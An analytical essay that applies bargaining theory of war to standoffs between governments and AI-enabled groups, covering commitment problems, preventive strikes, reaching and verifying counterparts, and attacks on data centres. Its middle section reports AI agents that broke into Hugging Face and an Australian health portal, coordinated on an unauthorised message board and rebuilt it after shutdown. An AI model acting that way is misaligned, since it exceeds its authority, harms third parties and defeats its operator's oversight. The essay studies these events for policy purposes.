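The government has a similar difficulty making a believable promise, because officials have less reason to honour an amnesty once a group has surrendered the AI that made it powerful. The group's leaders might remember Yevgeny Prigozhin, who made a deal with the Kremlin to end the Wagner mercenaries' mutiny against Russia's military leadership and died in a plane crash two months later.

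This difficulty arises whenever the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights if each small concession shifts the odds only slightly. War becomes possible when one concession changes the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. A deal over compute could proceed gradually, because chips can be handed over in small batches, but surrendering the only copy of a model's weights is a single large concession, more like giving up the pass.

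Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties that also apply to a company or an armed group. The first is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has changed who is powerful, and a penalty that seems huge now may seem trivial to an organisation that AI has made far richer. The second is that intentions can change, either because new people take over or because power changes the people who already have it. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if the other side is unsure that AI will bring dominance.

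They also suggest giving up the ability to do harm, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. For a group, this might mean surrendering chips or moving them to a data centre that the government can switch off. Similarly, Fearon argues that rising states can have good reason to limit their own new strength if this saves them from attack.

It might also be possible to build AI agents that carry out a promise automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this could cause a "commitment race", in which actors bind themselves to incompatible courses of action. A government might program a strike to launch automatically when a deadline passes, while the group sets its servers to publish its model if they go offline. Both threats would be more believable, but neither side could back down.

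### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to have only two possible outcomes. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this the weakest of the three explanations, because the two sides can usually add money to the deal or link the dispute to another issue. He notes that Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to divide building contracts among families.

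Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. In the first example, the government and the group could draw lots, with an 80% chance that the government gets everything. The draw would be worth 0.8 to the government and 0.2 to the group, compared with 0.70 and 0.05 from fighting. So even when the stake is all or nothing, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. The problem is that the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result.

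The stakes in most disputes over AI can be divided. A government and a company can agree on different rules for different uses, as OpenAI says it did with the Pentagon. The company can also give officials access in stages, or the two sides can let an outside auditor settle hard cases. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it is closer to all or nothing, but the two sides can still bargain over when the group publishes and which model it releases.

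### When the group is getting stronger

The examples so far treat the odds as fixed. Powell showed that a large, rapid change in the odds can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. Force is preventive when a state attacks now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later.

His own model runs over many rounds, but a two-period version shows the reasoning more simply. The stake is worth 1 in each period, and both periods count equally. A war in the first period decides who gets the stake in both, and the state loses c from fighting only once. The state's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. In the second period the group is strong enough to dictate terms, so it offers the state just enough to keep it from fighting.

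If the state fights now, it expects to get 2p1 − c. If it waits, the group can give it at most the whole stake in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the state gets only what a war would then be worth to it, p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c. The cost, c, cancels out, so the state fights now if 2p1 − p2 is greater than 1.

Here are three illustrative cases, with a cost to the state of 0.1:

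| Chance of winning now (p1) | Chance of winning later (p2) | 2p1 − p2 | Value of war now | Most the state can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.30 | Fight now |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.60 | Settle |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Settle |

In the first case, both sides could do better with a lasting deal than with war. The group could give the state the whole stake in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second. The state would get 1.6, compared with 1.5 from war, and the group would get 0.4, compared with 0.25. But once the second period came, the group could offer the state only 0.3 and keep 0.7. The state expects this, so it fights because it doesn't believe the group's promise of 0.6.

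Fearon explains that a declining state, like the one in this example, fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears that its rival will attack. He argues that the United States fought over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining so much control over oil that it could dictate terms, even though nobody expected Iraq to invade America. A government might similarly fear the terms that a company could set once it had become the government's only supplier of military AI.

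The third case has the same bleak future as the first, but the strike is less likely to work. If p2 is 0.4, fighting now is justified only if the state's chance of success is above 0.70. Officials who believe that time is against them therefore still have to show that force is likely enough to work.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse these answers:

- The cost cancels out only if it is the same in both periods. If the state depends on the group's AI, as the Pentagon depended on Claude, fighting now might cost it 0.35. War would then be worth 1.25 in the first case, which is less than the 1.30 it could get by waiting.
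- The group may have too little to offer today. If it could give the state only 0.8 in the first period, waiting would be worth 1.40 in the second case, and the state would fight.
- The group may not be able to dictate terms. If the state could keep more than four-fifths of what both sides save by avoiding a later war, it would settle even in the first case.
- Guarding against the group costs money. In the second case, defences that cost the state more than 0.05 in each period would tip it towards war.

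Powell gives an example of that last problem. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment, though it never started one.

In Powell's longer model, the declining side makes the offers and so keeps what is saved by avoiding war, which means the destructiveness of war matters again. If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, a patient state fights only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 0.25. If war destroys half, no fall in that chance is large enough to make the state fight.

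### Striking first

Pre-emptive force is a response to an attack that seems about to happen. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

A government and an AI-enabled group could be in a similar position. Suppose a surprise raid gives the government a 0.9 chance of winning, but its chance falls to 0.6 if the group moves first by attacking or by spreading copies of its model. The government wants at least 0.80 of what is in dispute to give up the raid, while the group would concede at most 0.75. No deal can hold, because the advantage of moving first (0.3) is greater than what the two sides would together lose by fighting (0.25). Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, explain this as another shift in power,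 because a side that doesn't strike gives the other side the chance to do so.

Fearon thinks cases this extreme are rare. He finds no evidence that even the European leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, thought this made war unavoidable. More often, the advantage of surprise narrows the settlement range and makes other problems harder to solve. A group could widen the range again by agreeing to measures that make secret copying slower or easier to detect. The government could do the same by making its networks harder to disable in a surprise attack.

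### Reasons to wait

A short delay can be valuable if the government uses it to learn how its chance of winning will change. Suppose that chance is 0.8 now and is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7 later. The later average is 0.55, so the formula gives 1.05 and the government should fight. But suppose it could find out which forecast is right by waiting a few weeks, during which its present chance would slip to 0.78. It would then fight and get 1.46 if the forecast of 0.4 is right, or settle and get 1.60 if the forecast of 0.7 is right. The average is 1.53, slightly more than the 1.50 it would get by fighting at once, and it has an even chance of avoiding war.

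The government can also use the time to get stronger. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell suspects that real shifts in power are often too small to cause wars in the way his theory describes, partly because a side that is falling behind can usually spend more on its military. Against an AI-enabled group, a government could repair its software, move essential services off the group's models and buy better AI from someone else. In the two-period example, a government with a 0.8 chance of winning now has no case for striking if it can keep its later chance at 0.6 or above.

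If the same AI spreads to other developers, the group loses its lead. Because competitors are close behind, a government that cannot match a rebellious company today may soon be able to buy similar AI elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But the spread of AI could also arm other dangerous groups, so the prospect of it is a better reason to wait when the threat comes from one group's exclusive control than when the AI is dangerous in anyone's hands.

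Finally, a government that waits can usually still strike later. A strike is irreversible, and if the government has overestimated the group, it will have needlessly killed people and lost a chance to settle. Waiting can also become irreversible if the group grows so strong that force could no longer succeed. The case for patience is therefore strongest when the government would notice the group getting stronger and still have time to act.

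### How long talks could last

The model's periods could be weeks or years. To turn them into dates, a government would need to know how fast its chance of winning was falling. If that chance started at 0.8 and fell by 0.03 a month, it would take between six and seven months to reach 0.6. Talks that stopped the group's growth before then would remove the reason to strike. If the chance fell by 0.1 a month, negotiators would have two months. The Pentagon and Anthropic talked for longer than that without reaching an agreement.

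Nobody measures that rate directly, but a related figure is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of AI capability. At the rates Barnett cites, the chips a group already owned could, over six months of talks, come to do the work of 1.7 to nearly 8 times as many. At the faster rate, a government could face a much more capable opponent when the talks ended, even if it had blocked every new shipment of chips.

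But the range is too wide to help much in setting a deadline, and the figure measures computing efficiency, not power over a state. It also applies only if the group keeps up with the latest methods. A gang running a stolen model might not, while a leading company might be inventing them.

Expert forecasts are no more precise. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since moved earlier quickly, and many people now expect AI at about that level within a decade. If AI speeds up AI research, a group's power could also grow faster than past trends suggest. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions take time to procure and produce. That would be a much bigger delay for a group that needed to build weapons than for one that only needed better hacking software.

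### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula is very sensitive to estimates of the government's later chance of winning. Under it, a government with a 0.8 chance of winning now should fight if its later chance will be 0.55 and settle if it will be 0.65. No intelligence agency is likely to predict the outcome of an unprecedented conflict that precisely. In 1904 most European observers shared Russia's confidence that it would beat Japan, and they were judging armies and navies, which are much easier to assess than AI. Officials should therefore distrust an argument for war that depends on a small difference in these estimates.

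The historical evidence for preventive war is also disputed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he doubts that this motive alone caused the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but when the crisis began they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, and that they then misjudged the risk. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. For advanced AI, Patell and Guest report that analysts differ widely over how likely preventive war between states would be.

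The theory also treats each side as having a single set of interests, which suits a government badly and a loosely organised group worse. Powell shows how divisions within a side can cause a war that neither side would want if it acted as a single unit. Suppose a settlement leaves the group with 0.2 of the stake, and its leaders take 80% of whatever the group has if they stay in charge, but only 20% if rivals replace them. The settlement makes them look weak and gives them only a 50% chance of staying in charge, so it is worth 0.10 to them. Winning a war would secure their position, so with a 20% chance of victory, war is worth 0.16 to them before costs. If they can push most of the costs on to their followers, they will choose to fight, although the group as a whole would get 0.2 from the settlement and only 0.05 from the war after costs.

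The same could happen on the government's side if a minister expected a successful raid to save his career. Within an AI company, the few executives who control its best model might have the most to lose from a settlement, and they would also be best able to wreck it.

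## Is there anyone to negotiate with?

Bargaining theory takes for granted that each side knows who the other is and can send it an offer. A government facing an AI-enabled group may have to establish both. Reachability, meaning whether it can find a counterpart, contact it and get a promise that binds the whole group, comes down to four tests:

- The government knows who is responsible.
- It has a channel to them, so it can send a message and get an answer.
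- The person it reaches can bind the group.
- It can check whether the group has complied.

### Finding out who did it

In two incidents in 2026, the intruders were AI agents belonging to OpenAI. These should have been easy cases, because OpenAI is a well-known company and had no plan to attack anyone, but the first test took nine days in one and twelve weeks in the other.

The first was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and they went looking for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers, where they were active from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the intrusion, but not which model powered it or who was running it. It had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI admitted responsibility, according to The Straits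 Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was among those affected, though this date is less certain because Hugging Face's co-founder dates the two firms' first contact to about 20 July. OpenAI's staff then traced a break-in on their own systems, found Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents had taken, and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

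During those nine days, the American government could have collected evidence, warned other companies, and asked every large AI developer to search its records. Asking developers would probably have been quickest, since the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's logs. The government could not have negotiated, because nobody had claimed the attack or demanded anything. It also had no sound target for a counterattack. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had relayed traffic through an account they had taken over on another company's service, so striking the apparent source could have hit a bystander.

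A hasty policy change could also have targeted the wrong models. On 20 July the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The model mainly responsible for the attack turned out to be an unreleased one from OpenAI. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to analyse the attack, because the commercial models it tried first would not process the attacker's code.

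In the second incident, on 18 June (early on the 19th in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It opened non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

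Australia did not know about the intrusion for those twelve weeks, so it could not investigate, protest or look for a culprit. Better monitoring of its portal might have caught the agent, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to find out why the existing monitoring had not (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). A strictly enforced duty to report could have alerted Australia four weeks earlier, when OpenAI found out. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

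In both cases the responsible company identified itself. A hostile group might not, although one that wants money or political concessions must eventually identify itself to collect them. The first test is therefore hardest with spies, saboteurs and runaway agents, which want nothing a government could offer in talks.

### Channels

OpenAI's warning to Australia also shows that a message can arrive long before it reaches the people who need to see it. The company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and told the prime minister's office only after nine days. A government that wants companies to report quickly needs a known address, monitored at all hours by someone who can reach a minister at any time.

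Besides speaking for companies, lawyers can carry messages for people who fear arrest, since they can explore terms without revealing where a client is.

Criminal groups often set up a channel for negotiation themselves. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files or threatens to publish them, normally leaves a link to a chat page. Victims and their insurers hire professional negotiators, who ask the gang to unlock a sample file as proof, argue down the price and gain time to restore systems from backups. A government could use the same chat page or advise a victim who is using it, but it would be talking to someone who uses a pseudonym and whose job is probably to collect payments. Intermediaries can also have interests of their own. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a professional negotiator with taking part in ransomware attacks.

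Talks with armed movements usually need a third country. Qatar let the Taliban open a political office in 2013, and the United States later used it to negotiate its withdrawal from Afghanistan. An intermediary state can guarantee envoys' safety and let both sides deny that they are talking, but it may also want to keep the group alive as a source of influence. Private go-betweens can be limited by laws against aiding listed groups.

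Incident hotlines connect governments, so they cannot reach a group directly. They matter when the group and its target are in different countries. A government could use one to tell a rival that a gang or runaway agents launched an attack from its own territory, or to ask a host state to shut down servers.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up such a line for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The line's scope is still vague. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who sits at each end and whether the text defines an "incident" (such as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash). In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks a hotline would help but points to a harder problem: if agents got into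 sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Progress since then has been slow. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries "are establishing", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans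 involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but neither his statement nor Xi's made clear who would answer a call on the channel.

Even a finished hotline can fail when governments need it most. Beijing suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and the two sides have made little use of it since agreeing to restore it in 2023 (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). This supports the view in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency begins.

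### Who can bind the group?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no single leader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how they worked together on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam summarises the findings in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The most prominent coordinator issued only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated work to others.

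If someone had persuaded that coordinator to stop, the other agents could have carried on. Something like this happened on a small scale when some agents objected to tasks on ethical grounds and others continued in their place (Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). Only OpenAI could bind all of them to an agreement, because it owned the computers they ran on. If they had moved to stolen machines, no one could have made a promise on their behalf. Officials in simulated crises have struggled even to address an AI that stays silent.

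Human groups have a milder version of this problem, called splintering, in which a faction rejects the deal and keeps fighting. The Real IRA broke away from the Irish Republican Army in 1997 because it opposed the peace process. The following year, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, it killed 29 people in Omagh.

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) studies civil wars in which several parties can each block a settlement by continuing to fight. He finds that wars with more of these parties last longer, and gives three reasons. Fewer deals satisfy everyone. Each party finds it harder to judge the strength of all the others. And each has an incentive to hold out, hoping that the last to sign will get the best terms.

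The earlier example, where the settlement range ran from 0.70 to 0.95 for the government, illustrates the first reason. If a faction can fight on alone and won't stop unless the group keeps at least 0.20, the government can get no more than 0.80, and the width of the settlement range shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. If the faction insists on 0.35, no deal is possible, because the government would get at most 0.65, which is below its minimum of 0.70.

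Cunningham studied armed organisations, which need recruits, weapons and money to keep fighting alone. A dissident with a copy of the model weights needs much less, so far more people could be able to wreck a settlement, though how much harm each could do depends on the model and on how many chips they can get. If a splinter group could run only a few copies of a mediocre model, a government might do best to sign with the majority and treat the rest as a police matter. A split can also help the government if a faction that wants to settle brings its knowledge of the group's systems with it.

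Criminal networks are particularly bad at making their members keep to a deal, since many are loose partnerships. In 2024 Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, paid a $22 million ransom to a gang called BlackCat. The gang appears to have kept all of it and closed down, cheating the freelance partner who had carried out the attack. A second gang then said it had the stolen data and demanded another ransom.

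### Checking a promise when the weights can be copied

Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count missiles. Ransomware victims likewise can't check whether a gang has kept copies of their stolen data. When British police took over the servers of the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid a ransom.

A government can partly verify a group's surrender of a model by checking the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the government has a reliable record of the original model's hash, it can confirm that the surrendered file is the real one. But the hash cannot show whether the group kept a copy on another machine, and a search for matching hashes would miss an altered copy because even slight retraining changes the code.

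The more people who have had access to the file, the more likely it is that a secret copy survives. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of keeping one. The chance that at least one copy survives is 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a government should care how many people could reach the file before talks began. A company that stores its weights on guarded servers and logs every access can offer much better evidence that no secret copies remain than a gang whose members passed the file around.

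Even a cooperative company may not know what its systems have done. OpenAI cut off its agents' message board after an outage on 4 July, but the agents had built another by 8 July. In September an outside researcher found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, activity that other researchers thought went beyond what OpenAI had described in its August report (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). A government that relied on the company's word that it had found everything would have been misled, though not deliberately.

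A deal is more likely to last if it covers things that inspectors can see. Inspectors in known data centres could fairly easily check a promise not to train a stronger model, because training needs so many chips, but a promise not to run an existing model on a few processors is close to impossible to check. The government could ask for chips, access to servers and a list of everyone who has handled the weights, and make its own concessions in stages so that it can stop if evidence of cheating appears. It should also assume that a copy of the model survives, and fix weaknesses in any systems that copy could attack.

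### How the four kinds of group compare

| Group | Who is responsible? | Is there a channel? | Can anyone bind the group? | Can the government check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Usually clear, once the company itself knows | Executives and lawyers | The board and chief executive, unless a faction controls the best model | Fairly well, if inspectors can enter its data centres |
| Criminal network | Often only a pseudonym | Usually only if it wants a payment | Rarely, because partners keep their own copies | Poorly |
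| Armed movement | Often clear, because it claims attacks | Intermediary states and go-betweens | Depends on its leaders' control | Attacks are visible, but hidden copies are not |
| Agents without orders | Can take weeks, and may depend on a developer's logs | Only through a developer or the owner of the machines | The developer, if it still controls them | Through logs, while the developer has them |

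A company is the easiest kind of group to negotiate with. But its chief executive might belong to a faction and sign an agreement in bad faith, so officials would also need their own contacts with the board, the security staff and the people who run the data centres.

Armed movements can be better negotiating partners than criminal networks, even though they are more violent. Their leaders want recognition, so they claim attacks and appoint spokesmen, and a movement with a chain of command may be able to enforce a ceasefire. Enforcement would be harder if members could do serious damage with free software and no longer needed the leadership's money or weapons.

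### Does talking reward violence?

Some governments refuse to talk to violent groups even when they can reach them. Their reasons, as the terrorism scholar Peter Neumann explains in *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2007), are that talks give such groups and their methods legitimacy, weaken people who have pursued the same cause peacefully, and set a dangerous precedent. Neumann still thinks governments can sometimes talk. Britain, for example, kept a secret channel to the IRA even after the group fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991. But he wants formal negotiations to wait until a group has declared a permanent end to its violence, and he thinks they suit groups that have begun to doubt whether violence works.

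Harmonie Toros disputes the premise in *'We Don't Negotiate with Terrorists!'* (2008). She argues that legitimacy can draw a group away from violence, because recognition gives its leaders a political route to their aims and a standing they could lose. She also thinks a group with many factions gives a government more people to approach, while others see only confusion.

Toros and Neumann disagree largely about whether recognition changes what a group does, which probably depends on what the group wants. Toros's argument is persuasive for a movement with political aims and supporters to represent, but weak for an extortion gang, which has no use for recognition and would count a payment as success. Neumann's worry about precedent is also stronger here than it was for the IRA, because building an underground army took years, while an imitator could download a hacking tool in an afternoon.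 Governments should therefore be especially reluctant to pay for an attack to stop.

Neumann's ceasefire condition also needs some adjustment, because a group could stop all its attacks and use the pause to copy its weights or improve its model. A useful ceasefire would include a freeze on new chips and on training, at least at sites the government can watch. A government can also exchange messages with a group without making concessions. Privately asking who is in charge gives the group very little legitimacy, and the answer is useful whatever the government does next.

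### Groups too obscure to contact

A government needs much the same information to attack a group as to negotiate with it: who belongs to the group, where they are and which machines they use. If it can't find anyone to talk to, it will therefore have trouble using force too, even though force may look like the only choice left. For example, a government that didn't know whose agents had broken into Hugging Face could not sensibly have chosen a target for a military strike.

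Being able to negotiate with a group doesn't always coincide with being able to use force against it. Police may trace an attack to a rented server and have the hosting company switch it off without learning who rented it. A ransomware gang may answer messages within minutes from a place nobody can find, so force isn't possible, though a long conversation may produce clues to where the gang is.

Defence is the most useful response to a group that a government can neither contact nor find. Hugging Face, for example, closed the flaws, replaced its stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew who had attacked it.

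## What could military force achieve against such a group?

Once a government has found a group, how much an attack achieves depends on which of the group's assets exist in only one place. The group may need months or years to replace a building full of advanced chips, but it loses almost nothing if an attack destroys one of two copies of the model weights. Force can therefore reduce how many copies of a model the group can run, and limit its ability to train a better one, while leaving it with the model.

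What force can achieve also depends on whether officials want to stop the group from using its AI or to acquire the AI for the state. Bombing can help only with the first goal.

### Data centres

The best evidence about bombed data centres comes from the 2026 war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on a vast scale.

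Amazon divides each region of its network into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if an accident disables one, the others can take over. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge* on 3 March that the disruption seemed local and limited and that repairs in the Emirates were progressing.

That proved far too optimistic. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). Over 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted that month, and Amazon had restored just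 five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

Amazon's customers fared much better than its buildings. The company advised them to leave after the first Bahrain zone failed, and most had left before the second failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The Czech portal Centrum.cz reports that one customer, the Middle Eastern platform Careem, moved its services overnight and announced a full recovery the next day.

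A group that owns its data centre, as Amazon does, could lose its buildings and chips for a long time. If it rents machines, as Careem does, it might lose a day, plus any data it had failed to copy. Bahrain's customers had weeks to move, but a group that expected an attack could copy its model weights in hours.

These were ordinary cloud facilities, so they are an imperfect guide to attacks on AI companies. Hindustan Times notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier targets, and puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. Repairs also had to take place during a war. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. Even if true, this would have made little immediate difference to customers, because the region had been offline since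 April. Recovery from a single strike in a country at peace might be much faster, unless the government also stopped the group from buying new chips.

Striking shared data centres also affects people unconnected to the group. The strikes on Amazon took down banking apps across the Gulf. On 5 April a US-Israeli strike hit a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran that supports thousands of digital services as well as Iran's AI platform, according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.

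Owners can also make the next attack harder. Emirati officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they are also considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. A group that survived a first strike would have the same reasons to disperse, though dispersing would take it far more money and time than it would take a gang renting a few servers.

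### Why the largest developers cannot easily escape

The most powerful AI companies have the most to lose from an attack on their buildings and would find it very hard to move out of reach. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that a company trying to escape American control would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. Redwood thinks the president could block the move without new laws.

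Chips are the largest obstacle. Taking them out of the country counts as an export, even if the company doesn't sell them. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, its most likely suppliers of computing, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. If the company left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones abroad, the US government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it.

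Money would be nearly as difficult to move. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Every major bank that wants to do business in America would then have to avoid the company, which would struggle even to pay salaries. Hundreds or thousands of employees could not emigrate unnoticed. The model weights would be easiest to move, but a very capable model that appeared abroad without a large training run would attract suspicion, and the executives could go to prison.

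Because of this dependence, a government has little need to bomb such a company. It can achieve most of the same effect through suppliers, banks and data centre owners, and it can undo those measures if the company settles. The government also has more time to negotiate, since the company can't quietly move its main assets during talks.

Redwood was writing about a company that wants to relocate, which is a milder problem than a company that wants to defy the state. Redwood assumes that the government still functions and that banks and suppliers obey it. It also concedes that a company might abandon its American assets and stay competitive if it were already extremely far ahead of its competitors. A government would most fear that kind of company, although the company would still need to get chips from somewhere.

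### Power and network links

A government could stop every chip at a site by cutting off its electricity. If the equipment isn't damaged, the government can restore power after a deal. That makes a power cut easier to use in coercive diplomacy than bombing, which leaves a company with less to save by giving in. Data centres keep backup supplies and some AI companies generate their own power, so the effect might not be immediate. An attack on the wider grid would also cut off power to homes and hospitals.

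Cutting a site's network links would stop the group from serving customers, attacking others over the internet or sending out copies of its model's weights. But the model could keep running inside the building and controlling any machines on the site. A company that had automated its research could also continue developing a better model there. Cutting the links would work only while the government controlled the connections, and it would not affect copies already sent elsewhere.

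### People and seized laboratories

Arresting or killing a group's leaders could stop them from planning new operations, but the group's AI model would remain, and AI agents already running might continue without them. The effect also depends on how rare the targets' skills are. In August 2015 an American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for Islamic State. That December another strike killed Siful Sujan, a computer engineer who had reportedly taken over his role. Studies of killing the leaders of armed groups have found mixed results. Tools that need little expertise should make a group's members even easier to replace.

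At a frontier company, the researchers matter much more. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent several years in a technical role at one, argues that much of such a company's success depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. A government can seize chips and files, but it can't make a researcher work 80 hours a week or share a good idea. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and could easily find work elsewhere.

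In the essay's scenario, the government forces a company to retrain its model. The company complies but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, the remaining teams have to reorganise, and investors begin to worry that the state will take the company's technology. By the time the government gains control, the company has fallen behind its competitors.

This thought experiment shows how a seizure might fail, but not how likely failure is. Its best real example is Meta, which hired leading researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the top American companies when the essay appeared in early 2026. Money and talent were evidently not enough for Meta, but a government that seized a working laboratory would also get the weights, code and training data, which Meta could not take from its competitors.

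The staff's power to refuse matters most if the state wants to stay at the frontier. If officials only want to switch off a dangerous system, mass resignations would hardly hinder them and might even help. If they need a cyber-defence tool for the next few weeks, the existing weights and a few willing engineers might be enough. But if they want a lasting lead, they need people to build the next model. jhallard estimates that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese developers in early 2026. If a seized model stopped improving and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the state would lose that lead in about seven months.

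Automation could weaken the staff's position. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The government could control the second company more easily, because it can replace executives or threaten them with prosecution. jhallard therefore suggests that the state might gain control more safely by waiting. But automation would also make the company more dangerous to leave alone, because it would remove the employees who might expose an executive's plan to seize power.

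### Money

Large AI companies need constant funding for electricity, salaries and chips, so freezing their accounts could quickly halt their growth. Their model weights and machines would survive, and they could resume work if they regained access to the money.

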